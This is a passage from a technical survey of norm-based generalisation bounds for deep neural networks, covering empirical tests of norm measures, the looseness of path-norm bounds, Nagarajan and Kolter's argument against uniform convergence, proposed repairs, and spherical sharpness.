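| Measure, CIFAR-10 | τ | Pairs ranked correctly | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | 22% | −0.48 |
| Spectral bound with zero references | −0.54 | 23% | −0.43 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.30 | 35% | 0.12 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | 37% | −0.34 |
| Overall Euclidean length | 0.07 | 54% | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% | 0.31 |

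Networks with a larger product of spectral norms usually had a smaller generalisation gap, the opposite of what the bounds suggest. The spectral bound was negatively correlated with the gap for each of the seven settings taken separately. The correlation was most negative for depth (−0.91), because deeper networks had larger products and smaller gaps. It was also strongly negative for dropout (−0.76) and the learning rate (−0.67). More dropout usually shrinks the gap but seems to increase the norms.

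The Frobenius-norm measure fails mostly because it multiplies the layers' norms together. This product correlates well with the gap when only the weight decay (0.73) or only the learning rate (0.54) changes, but the correlation is strongly negative when only the depth changes (−0.91). Jiang and colleagues also tried multiplying the geometric mean of the layers' squared norms by the depth. This raised τ from −0.30 to 0.42 and the correlation for depth to 0.91. The same change to the spectral norms raised τ only to 0.10, and Ψ stayed negative, so the spectral norms have a problem besides depth.

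The path norm is the defenders' strongest evidence. It was positively correlated with the generalisation gap for all seven settings in the main results, and its τ was 0.56 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 its τ was 0.37, barely above the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a measure that records only depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. But that measure's Ψ would be 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the path norm, so the path norm does contain information beyond depth.

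The best measure overall was a form of sharpness, not a norm. It measures how much the weights can change relative to their size before the training error rises, and it had a τ of 0.48 and a Ψ of 0.52.

The study covers small networks and two image datasets. Every network had batch normalisation, so the study can't show whether normalisation lowers the norms. But it tests the claim that, among normalised networks, those with smaller effective norms generalise better. For the product of spectral norms, which appears in the best-known bounds, this claim was wrong for more than three-quarters of the pairs.

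### Averages and worst cases

A measure that predicts generalisation well on average may still fail badly for one kind of change. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalisation has to be judged by its worst failures, because a theory that explains the effect of the learning rate but predicts the effect of depth in the wrong direction hasn't explained generalisation.

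They trained similar networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, using ten random seeds for each. They used neither weight decay nor dropout, and they too folded batch normalisation into the weights. They then compared pairs of combinations that differ in one setting, for example two blocks of layers against three. For each pair they calculated how often a measure wrongly predicts the direction of the change in the gap. A score of 0 means never, 0.5 is as good as a coin flip and 1 means always. They ignored pairs whose test errors were too close to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

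Each of the 24 measures tested had at least one comparison with a score of 1, meaning that the measure was wrong for every combination of seeds. Rejecting a measure for one failure among thousands of comparisons would be harsh, but many measures were wrong in most comparisons when only the depth changed. The spectral measures also did badly on average, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' study.

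The effect of training set size was easier to predict, and most of the measures correctly fell as the data grew. The exceptions included some products of Frobenius norms, which rose with the number of examples even after division by √n, mostly in the shallowest and narrowest networks. The growth that Nagarajan and Kolter found can therefore also occur with batch normalisation, even in effective norms, but it wasn't the usual outcome. In their own experiments, the growth was steepest at a batch size of one, which few people use.

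Norms did predict the effect of the learning rate better than the other measures. The path norm did well on average, as it had for Jiang and colleagues, and was among the best at predicting the size of the gap instead of its direction. When Dziugaite and colleagues looked at SVHN alone, the path norm was reliable in most comparisons.

A linear classifier illustrates how a norm can be a useful predictor in some settings and not in others. A support vector machine chooses the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A bound on its test error grows with the length of w, and the bound can be informative because a short w means that the classes lie far apart. But if you multiply w by ten after training, the bound becomes worse and every prediction stays the same. The length of w depends on both the data and the training rule, so it indicates how well separated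 the classes are only as long as training keeps the two connected. That connection isn't guaranteed to hold when the optimiser, the depth or the learning rate changes.

### Small changes to the training recipe

Zhang and Louis tested this connection by changing one training setting that hardly affects the test error. Besides the scale-invariant MNIST networks described earlier, they trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They calculated the path norm for three recipes.

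| Recipe | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | stays near 0.1, with rises and falls |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error curves were close together for all three recipes, but switching the optimiser alone changed the path norm by a factor of up to a million. Dividing the norm by the margin didn't help, because the ratio rose and fell with the norm. The same pattern appeared with other measures and architectures. For DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the distance from the starting weights fell steadily with more data under SGD, but under Adam it fell and then rose again.

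The learning rate can also reverse how the norm changes as labels get worse. In another experiment with SGD, Zhang and Louis fixed the training set at 10,000 images and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that norms rise with random labels, one of the main results in favour of norms, therefore depends on how the networks were trained.

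The mismatch was even greater when Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of MNIST images at random, and differently for training and test images. A fully connected network then had a test error of about 50%, no better than guessing on their two-class version of the task. Its path norm was between 0.1 and 6.6, depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule. At the lower end, this was smaller than the path norm of some networks trained on unshuffled images, which had a test error of about 3%.

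ResNet-50 has batch normalisation. Zhang and Louis take their definitions from Dziugaite and colleagues, who folded batch normalisation into the weights, but don't say whether they did the same. If any layers kept their raw weights, part of the swings would come from the arbitrary scale of those weights. The comparison of 10,000 networks by Jiang and colleagues is safer evidence in this respect, although its disagreements between norms and test error are smaller.

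### How far a measure moves when the test error doesn't

To compare measures on the same footing, Zhang and Louis define a spread score. They take all pairs of training runs r and s that have the same architecture and dataset and whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. For a measure C, the score is

$$\text{spread}(C) = \operatorname{median}_{(r,s)}\,\big|\ln C_r - \ln C_s\big|.$$

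If two runs have path norms of 10 and 30, their difference on this scale is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Raising e to the power of the score therefore gives the typical factor by which the measure differs between two networks that perform equally well. Because the scale is logarithmic, multiplying a measure by a constant such as 1,000 doesn't change its score.

The runs cover three architectures (a small Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. For each of the six architecture-dataset combinations, Zhang and Louis used seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the median over the six combinations.

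| Measure | Spread score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| Spectral norms, geometric mean of the layers | 0.857 | 2.4 |
| Overall Euclidean length | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.467 | about 10²⁸ |

The number of weights scores zero only because two runs with the same architecture have the same number of weights, however they are trained. Zhang and Louis say that a low score doesn't make a measure good, and the number of weights is a poor guide to test error in large networks. A measure can also vary too little. Their basic PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different.

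The path norm's typical factor of 2.9 is much smaller than the swings in the ResNet-50 curves, which are up to a millionfold, because the score is a median over many pairs of runs, while the curves show three recipes that differ a lot. Both are accurate, but the score better reflects the usual effect of changing the recipe.

The factor of 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms comes mostly from depth. The geometric mean of the same norms varies by a factor of 2.4, but multiplying the norms of dozens of layers that have all shifted in the same direction compounds the difference. The score was 3.6 (a factor of about 40) for the shallow Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 and 190 (a factor of more than 10⁸²) for DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST. A bound proportional to this product would change by the same factor without a corresponding change in test error.

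Random seeds don't explain these differences. Zhang and Louis subtracted the spread between runs that differ only in their seed from the spread between runs with different settings. For the product of spectral norms, the remainder was 73.8, so the training settings cause nearly all of the variation.

### Norms that grow after the training set is fitted

As the first section mentioned, the weights can keep growing after a network has fitted its training set. A one-weight example shows how slowly this can happen. Suppose the classifier has a single weight w, the only training example has the input 1, and the loss is e^(−w). Gradient descent with very small steps gives

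$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e^{-w}, \qquad w(t) = \ln(1+t) \quad\text{if } w(0)=0.$$

The classification is correct as soon as w is positive, and it never changes after that. But w reaches 4.6 at time 100 and 9.2 at time 10,000, and it keeps growing as long as training continues. The margin grows at the same rate as w, so their ratio stays constant in this example.

Zhang and Louis cite Soudry and colleagues (2018) for the general case, in which a classifier can separate the data and the norm grows without limit but the classification error does not suffer. They also cite Hoffer and colleagues (2017), who observed that longer training can leave the test error unchanged or lower it.

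In their own measurements with ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the growth depended on the optimiser. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted its training set after about 27 epochs. The path norm was then near 500 and fell slowly, while the overall length of the weights stayed flat. With Adam at 0.01, fitting took about 114 epochs. The path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the run and kept rising after the network had fitted the data, as did the overall length and the distance from the starting weights. With Adam at 0.001, the path norm fell sharply, then rose moderately once the network had fitted the data. The test errors were similar in all three runs.

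Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the scores along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. This fits how Adam works. SGD's steps shrink with the gradients, so its weights almost stop moving once the network has fitted the data, whereas Adam's weights keep moving because its steps don't shrink in this way.

The inverse margin fell quickly early in training and then stayed near its lowest value for both optimisers. Only the measures tied to the size of the weights kept changing when the test error did not.

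### Whether a measure should react to the optimiser

The optimiser's effect on the norm can be worked out exactly in linear regression with more unknowns than data points. The training method determines which of the many perfect fits it finds, as in the earlier comparison of weight normalisation with gradient descent. Suppose it finds the one with the smallest ℓₚ norm, the p-th root of the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and values of p closer to 1 favour solutions with a few large weights. The same solution can also be measured with an ℓᵣ norm, which uses a different power r. For p between 1 and 2, Zhang and Louis report that the ℓᵣ norm keeps growing with the number of data points if r is less than 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is greater.

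When r = 1.5, the ℓᵣ norm keeps growing with more data if training finds the solution with the smallest ℓ₂ norm, because the threshold is then 2, which is above r. If training finds the solution with the smallest ℓ₁.₅ norm, the threshold is 1 and the ℓᵣ norm levels off. The size of r matters because a low r gives a lot of weight to many tiny entries. For example, ten thousand weights of 0.01 have an ℓ₁ norm of 100, an ℓ₂ norm of 1 and an ℓ₄ norm of 0.1.

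How a norm changes with the amount of data therefore depends on both the norm and the solution that training tends to find. Zhang and Louis think something similar happens in ResNet-50. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate may change the kind of solution that training tends to find, and therefore the trend of the path norm. For deep networks, this is an analogy that has not been proved.

It also suggests an objection to their whole argument. If the optimiser changes which function the network learns, a good measure should change with the optimiser. Many researchers believe that the optimiser, learning rate and batch size affect generalisation, and a measure that didn't change with them would fail to reflect real differences between training recipes.

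Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the function changes in ways that matter. They object to measures that vary widely while the test error and predictions stay essentially the same. They therefore recommend comparing optimisers at matched points, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, or using rescaled training runs known to compute the same function.

This answer is fully convincing for the scale-invariant networks, whose matched runs make identical predictions. It is weaker for ResNet-50, because two networks with the same test error can mislabel different images, so the path norm may well reflect a real difference between them. But that difference doesn't affect how often the networks are wrong on new data, which a capacity measure is supposed to predict.

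As with weight normalisation, networks with huge norms and low test error don't contradict norm-based bounds, because a bound is only an upper limit. But this also means that the bounds can't explain why those networks generalise, and most of the networks in these experiments are of that kind.

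## How loose the bounds are, and the attempts to repair them

Critics say that norm-based bounds are far too large, that they often move in the wrong direction when the data or the training recipe changes, and that the method of proof may be unable to explain generalisation at all. A sharper proof could fix the size and a better norm could fix the direction, but neither would help if the method itself fails. The previous section covered the direction, including norms that grow so fast with the training set that the bounds rise. This section covers the size and the method.

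### Thirty orders of magnitude

A bound is informative only if it is about as small as the error it limits. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, applied this test to ResNets trained on ImageNet. These networks typically mislabel fewer than 30% of their training images, and their classification loss is between 1 and 2, so the bound on the generalisation gap must be around 1 or less.

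Theirs is the first path-norm bound to cover pooling, skip connections and biases together. For a network with one kind of max-pooling, and on average over training sets, it is

$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\frac{4BCL}{\sqrt n}\,P,\qquad C=\sqrt{D\ln(5K)+\ln\!\big(2.5\,(d_{\text{in}}+1)\,d_{\text{out}}\big)}.$$

P is the largest path norm allowed, D is the depth, K is the number of activations that a max-pooling unit compares (9 here), and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. B ≈ 2.6 is the largest input value, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the scores (√2 for the classification loss). The proof adapts the exponential trick of Golowich and colleagues, but it removes one neuron at a time instead of one layer at a time, because the layers of a network with skip connections don't form a simple sequence.

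With 1,268,355 training images, the factor in front of P is about 0.12 for ResNet18, so the path norm would have to be around 10 or less for the bound to be 1 or less. The trained network's path norm is 1.3 × 10³⁰. If it stayed there, bringing the bound down to 1 would take about 10⁶⁴ images. The table also gives the version of the path norm that squares each path's product.

| Network | 4BC/√n | Path norm | Squared version |
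|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 |
| ResNet34 | 0.11 | overflow | 110 |
| ResNet50 | 0.14 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet101 | 0.19 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet152 | 0.23 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

"Overflow" means the value exceeded the largest number a 32-bit format can hold, about 3 × 10³⁸. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues compared networks using the squared version, which is much smaller, so their fairly good results for the path norm don't support the quantity in this theorem. Gonon and colleagues think a bound built on the squared version deserves attention.

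Gonon and colleagues treat batch normalisation as a fixed linear rescaling, as it is at test time, so the arbitrary length of the raw weights cancels out of the path norm. The result is still as discouraging as the upper bound of 10²⁵ on ResNet18's Lipschitz constant that Than's measurements imply, so batch normalisation doesn't cause the looseness. Gonon's framework doesn't cover attention or layer normalisation, whose divisor changes with the input.

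Bounds that multiply the layers' norms would do no better. One such product multiplies each layer's largest row sum, where a row sum is the sum of the absolute weights into one unit. In the small network of the first section, this product is 2 × 3 = 6, but the path sums into the two outputs are only 2 and 3. The product is larger because it combines the largest row of each layer even when no path connects them. Rescaling the first hidden unit's incoming weights from 2 to 1, and its outgoing weight from 1 to 2, leaves the function unchanged and lowers the product to 3. Gonon and colleagues prove that the path norm never exceeds the product and equals it after the right rescaling. The product can also be very large when the path norm is zero. If the first layer feeds only one hidden unit and the second layer reads only another, the network always outputs zero, however large its weights.

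The bounds are loose partly because they treat every input as if it activated every path. But ReLU switches off many paths for any given image, and max-pooling over nine activations passes on only one.

Pruning lowers the path norm because a single zero weight removes every path through it. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights of a ResNet18 and retrained the rest. Each round lowered the path norm by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, and after 19 rounds it was about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the unpruned one. Networks with much smaller path norms can therefore perform well, but the bound is still about 16 orders of magnitude too large. The path norm also seems unlikely to govern test accuracy, since it can fall by at least five orders of magnitude while accuracy rises only slightly or stays about the same.

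### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Better norms and sharper proofs can tighten these bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter argue that for some networks no such improvement will tighten them enough. Their main example is a linear classifier that can be checked by hand.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it points one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. The noise part is random, with variance 32/D in each coordinate, and has nothing to do with the label. Its squared length is about 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to raise the score of the correct class. The learned weights are

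$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2n\,u, \qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_{i,\text{noise}}.$$

The signal weights are exactly right. The noise weights are a record of the training examples' noise.

Suppose D is 1,000 times n. The signal then adds 4 to the score of the correct class. For a new input, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 1, because a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all the training ones. The classifier is wrong only if that amount is below −4, which happens for about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. For a training input, the noise weights contain that input's own noise, which adds 32, so the score is about 36.

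If we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set and keep the signal and labels the same, each input's noise now contributes −32. The score is then about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

Noise and reversed noise are equally likely, so the reversed set is as typical a sample as the original. Uniform convergence requires training and test error to be close for every function in the class on every typical sample. It allows a small share δ of samples to be left out, but they must be the same samples for every function. Leaving out one set from every original and reversed pair would mean discarding half of all samples. If δ is at most a quarter, many pairs survive, and for these the classifier has a test error near 0 but an error of 100% on the reversed set.

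The theorem makes this precise for the smallest class that could work, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples. When D is large enough compared with n, every classifier in this class has a test error of at most ε, yet the best possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. A norm limit can't help, because it is meant to remove functions that training would never choose, and this class already excludes them.

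The ordinary norm-based bound fails on the same example. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36. The linear bound from the second section, divided by the margin, is 6√n × 5.7 / (36√n) ≈ 0.94, and the factor of 2 in the theorem makes it about 1.9. The √n cancels, so the bound never improves with more data. Normalising the weights to length 1 wouldn't change this, because the margin would shrink by the same factor.

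Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The network separated points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Its test error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which produces another typical sample. The network misclassified every point in this new sample, even with about 60,000 points. They conjecture that gradient descent often finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training points, which rarely affect new inputs but are enough to break uniform convergence.

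Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge two limits of their theorem. It covers only two-sided guarantees, in which neither training nor test error may exceed the other by much, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. On the first limit, they argue that all existing proofs are in effect two-sided, and show that this includes PAC-Bayes bounds. The second limit matters more in practice, since most normalised networks are trained with weight decay.

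### No bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no such bound exists for overparameterised classes, whatever the proof technique.

The argument applies to any class that can label some set of d images in every possible way. The largest such d is the class's VC dimension. Suppose an algorithm trains on half of these images and returns a classifier h that fits them. Perhaps the algorithm always prefers h, and h also gives the true labels of the other half, so its error is zero. Or perhaps the algorithm picked h at random from all the classifiers that fit, in which case h mislabels about half of the unseen images, and its error over all d images is about a quarter.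 A bound that depends only on h and the training set has the same value in both cases, so it must be off by at least an eighth in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that any such bound is off by about this much for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source that they consider.

Adding information about the algorithm helps less than one might hope. They prove that if an algorithm learns one part of a rich class well, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on all data sources. In one example, the functions take a weighted sum of the inputs and return the remainder after division by 11. Any wrong function in this class errs on 10/11 of the inputs, so the test error is either 0 or about 91%. For learners with a built-in preference for part of the class, the best possible estimate of the test error is off by 0.45 at least 40% of the time. Choosing between the two values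 by coin flip would be wrong 50% of the time.

These results cover data sources with arbitrary labels, which photographs don't have, so the theorem doesn't rule out a tight bound for ResNets on ImageNet. Gastpar and colleagues argue that it applies to most published norm-based bounds because those bounds don't restrict the data or the algorithm, but they acknowledge that others may read the bounds differently or may not care about uniform tightness. They advise stating which data sources or algorithms a bound is meant for. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) focuses on the algorithm and tries to certify how much a trained network's loss could change if someone replaced some of the training examples.

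### Bounding a simpler predictor

The replies to Nagarajan and Kolter accept their theorem and look for ways around it. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor Q, a surrogate that resembles the trained predictor h but depends less on the details of the training set. On average over training sets, the gap for h splits into three parts:

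$$\text{gap}(h)=\big[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle part. The other two measure how much the surrogate differs from the real predictor and need separate arguments.

One of their examples has the same structure as the reversed noise. Inputs are strings of bits, and the learner labels every input correctly except those obtained by reversing every bit of a training input. Such inputs almost never occur, but the learner gets the whole reversed training set wrong, so uniform convergence fails. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input at random. This leaves the average test error unchanged and barely changes the training error. The error on the reversed training set drops from 100% to about 2⁻ᵏ, because the redrawn bits rarely all match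 the originals. For strings of 100 bits and 50,000 training examples, redrawing 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.06% on the gap, while redrawing 20 gives about 71%.

Their other example is linear regression with more unknowns than data points and noisy labels. The trained predictor h is the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, and the surrogate is what the same procedure would find if the labels had no noise. The surrogates satisfy uniform convergence under suitable conditions, but the last part of the split tends to the variance of the noise rather than to zero, because h fits the noise and the surrogate doesn't. Negrea and colleagues describe their approach as separating what uniform convergence explains from what it doesn't.

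The surrogate must retain some, but not all, of the original network's information about the training data. If it retains none, the middle part is zero and the whole gap moves into the last part, while retaining everything brings back the original problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of this defence. Setting the noise weights in their example to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but they object that this wouldn't fully explain why the original classifier works. Their objection is fair if the goal is a guarantee about the original network. It seems less damaging if the goal is an explanation, because knowing that a network consists of a simple rule plus harmless noise is informative. This explanation still lacks a way to find the simple rule inside a deep network.

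### Counting only perfect fits

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) keeps the original predictor and changes which functions the bound covers. It also studies linear regression with noisy labels, where a fixed number of features carry the signal and a huge number of tiny "junk" features, with total variance λ, carry none. The shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly uses the junk features to absorb the label noise. These features contribute almost nothing to predictions on new inputs, so the test error approaches the noise variance, the lowest possible value, as long as λ grows more slowly than the number of training examples n.

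A norm limit alone is not enough to show this. The squared length of the solution grows as n/λ, while the error in estimating how the features vary shrinks only as √(λ/n), so the worst gap among all weight vectors of that length grows roughly as √(n/λ). With 50,000 examples and λ = 224, n/λ is also about 224 and the worst gap is around 15 times the noise variance, although the predictor is nearly perfect.

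Restricting the class to typical outputs of the algorithm doesn't help either, for the reason Nagarajan and Kolter found. A predictor trained on data with the junk features reversed has a low test error, but on the original data it predicts roughly the opposite of each label's noise. Its squared error on the original data is therefore four times the noise variance, which exceeds its test error by three times the noise variance.

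Zhou and colleagues point out that this failure is harmless. The predictor has a high error on a training set it wasn't trained on and a low error on new data, whereas overfitting means a low training error and a high error on new data. They therefore require uniform convergence only for predictors that fit the given training set exactly, which excludes the troublesome one. With this restriction they prove that the error of the solution with the smallest norm approaches the lowest possible error, and they also bound the error of solutions with somewhat larger norms. In their setting, a small norm and a perfect fit are enough together, but neither is enough alone.

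This is the best theoretical result in support of norm-based explanations, because the norm has a real role in it and the proof deals directly with a predictor that fits noisy labels exactly. But it covers linear regression with normally distributed data, and the norm is that of weights that act directly on the inputs. Nobody has an equivalent for a deep network with normalisation layers, where it isn't clear which norm to use. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) concludes that these replies need either a surrogate predictor or a restricted setting.

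### Tighter bounds from rescaling, sensitivity and rank

Of the attempts to tighten existing bounds, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) makes the most concrete gains. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the KL divergence, which measures how far the noisy trained weights are from the prior. This divergence can change even when the function doesn't. For example, if a hidden ReLU unit has weight w₁ before it and w₂ after it, multiplying w₁ by c and dividing w₂ by c doesn't change the function. But for a prior of standard deviation s and noise proportional to the weights, the divergence grows as c²w₁²/s². If w₁ = s and c = 100, it reaches about 10,000. With n training examples, the usual penalty is roughly the square root of the divergence divided by 2n, so with 50,000 examples this rescaling would add about 0.32 to the bound.

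Rouchouse and colleagues give an algorithm that is guaranteed to find, among all such rescalings, the one with the smallest divergence. They tested it on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an average test accuracy of 97.49%, and on a convolutional network that reached 86% on CIFAR-10. The divergence was typically about four times smaller and the bounds about half as large, which made some vacuous bounds informative. They also prove that working with the paths through the network instead of the weights can only lower the divergence further, but nobody can yet compute that version in general.

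*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* changes the noise instead. The 2017 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues adds the same amount of noise to every weight, even though a network's output may be much more sensitive to some weights than to others. The newer proof lets the amount vary between weights, based on a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each one. Some choices of matrix recover older bounds, and others give comparable or tighter bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. The improvement is in the formulas, which still contain spectral norms.

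Trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank, meaning that they act along only a few directions. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses this property to derive a tighter bound. For a network of depth L and width W whose weight matrices have rank r, the number of examples the bound requires grows as WrL², up to logarithms. For 20 layers of width 512 and rank 10, this is about 2 million, compared with about 105 million at full rank, but it is still far more than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

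Their bound has a parameter p between 0 and 2 that shifts it between depending on the number of parameters and depending on their norms. The number of examples required includes the product of spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). With p = 0.1, a product of 10²⁵ contributes a factor of about 240, compared with 10⁵⁰ in the 2017 spectral bounds. So the bound improves largely by relying less on norms. Ledent and colleagues describe the earlier norm-based bounds as vacuous by large margins.

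### Bounds for compressed networks

The tightest bounds for deep networks measure something other than norms, namely how briefly someone could describe the network. The simplest version of the argument goes as follows. A description of b bits can specify at most 2ᵇ networks, and for a list that small, fixed before seeing the data, training and test error are close for all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

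$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each takes 53 million bits to describe, which gives a penalty of about 19 with 50,000 examples. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require a description of about 1,400 bits. To obtain compression bounds, researchers therefore train the network in a form with few adjustable numbers, or convert it to one, and quantise those numbers, meaning they round them coarsely.

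Lotfi and colleagues published bounds of this type in 2022, with a PAC-Bayes penalty in place of the bit count. Their bounds were the tightest at the time, and they argued that this tightness lets the bounds explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis split such bounds into training error and penalty and found that the quantised network's training error is large. As the training set grows, this error rises towards the quantised network's test error, so it makes up most of the final bound. The KL divergence in the penalty stays almost the same on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In Zhang and Louis's view, the bound reflects the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises.

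The flat divergence is not much of a problem, because if the divergence is constant, the penalty falls as the training set grows. A good bound should behave this way, and the norm-based bounds in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments did not. The objection about the training error is more serious. The original network fits its training data almost perfectly and the compressed one doesn't, so they are different predictors. In the terms of Negrea and colleagues, the compressed network is a surrogate, and the bound covers only the middle part of the split. It guarantees that the compressed network doesn't overfit, but doesn't explain why the original network does better despite having memorised every example.

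*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists two 2024 papers by Lotfi and colleagues among the positive signs for this kind of explanation, and cites negative results from Nagarajan and Kolter, Gastpar and colleagues, and others. It concludes that it is unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, and not on the trained weights. The bound was informative on two-class versions of the datasets. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, and rose with the share of wrong labels. However, the approximation they use to calculate it, which is meant for very wide networks, can't represent learned features. The bound also applies to a network drawn at random from those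 that fit the training set, not to the trained one, and it can't show the effect of the optimiser.

### What a loose bound can explain

A bound can be tight without explaining why a network generalises. Testing a network on 10,000 held-out images gives its error to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99% confidence, but Gastpar and colleagues point out that this kind of test gives little idea why the network generalises as well as it does.

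A loose bound could still explain a good deal. If a bound were a hundred times too large but rose and fell with the test error as the data, depth or optimiser changed, it would be reasonable to think that it contained the right quantities and that the proof was loose by a constant factor. Bounds for linear classifiers come close to this when training keeps the norm tied to how well separated the classes are.

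That excuse doesn't apply to the norm-based bounds for deep networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* calls it a "double blow" that they are too loose to be of practical use and also rank networks inaccurately. The theory attributes a network's generalisation to its small norm, but a path norm of 10³⁰ isn't small by the theory's own standard of about 10.

Nagarajan and Kolter set out five requirements for a satisfying bound. It should be small, change with width and depth as the test error does, apply to the unmodified network that training produced, rise with the share of random labels, and fall with more data at the same rate as the error. In 2019, they knew of no bound that met all five. The repairs since then all have limitations. Compression bounds are small but apply to a modified network, the rescaled PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with noisy weights, and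 the result of Zhou and colleagues applies to linear regression.

Even a bound that met all five could at best explain why a network's test error stays close to its training error. It wouldn't explain why a network with a small norm can fit photographs in the first place. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this gap with a puzzle. A function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and you have to guess its value at 0. Most people would choose f(x) = x, which belongs to a family of 361 straight-line functions modulo 19. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three points modulo 19 and gives 9 at 0. It belongs to another family of 361 functions, those that begin with x³ − 4x². If you choose the family before seeing the data, both have the same theoretical guarantee against overfitting, but you can't use that guarantee to work out which family contains a function that fits.

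## Explanations that do not rest on weight norms

The rival accounts concern how normalisation changes the solution that training reaches. In most of them, the weight norm matters only through the effective learning rate, so the explanation can hold even if the global norm grows.

### Flatness measured on the unit sphere

Many researchers believe that flat minima, where the loss barely rises when the weights move a little, generalise better than sharp ones. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. In a normalised network this number is as arbitrary as the raw norm, because rescaling the weights changes the curvature but not the loss. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) twice shows that multiplying the weights by ten divides the curvature by a hundred, so any sharp minimum can be made to look flatter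 this way.

Lyu and colleagues therefore measure the curvature after rescaling the weights to length one. They call the result **spherical sharpness**:

$$S(w)=\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\nabla^2 L\!\left(\tfrac{w}{\|w\|}\right)\right)=\|w\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\nabla^2L(w)\right),$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. It depends only on the direction of the weights, so growing weights can neither raise nor lower it.

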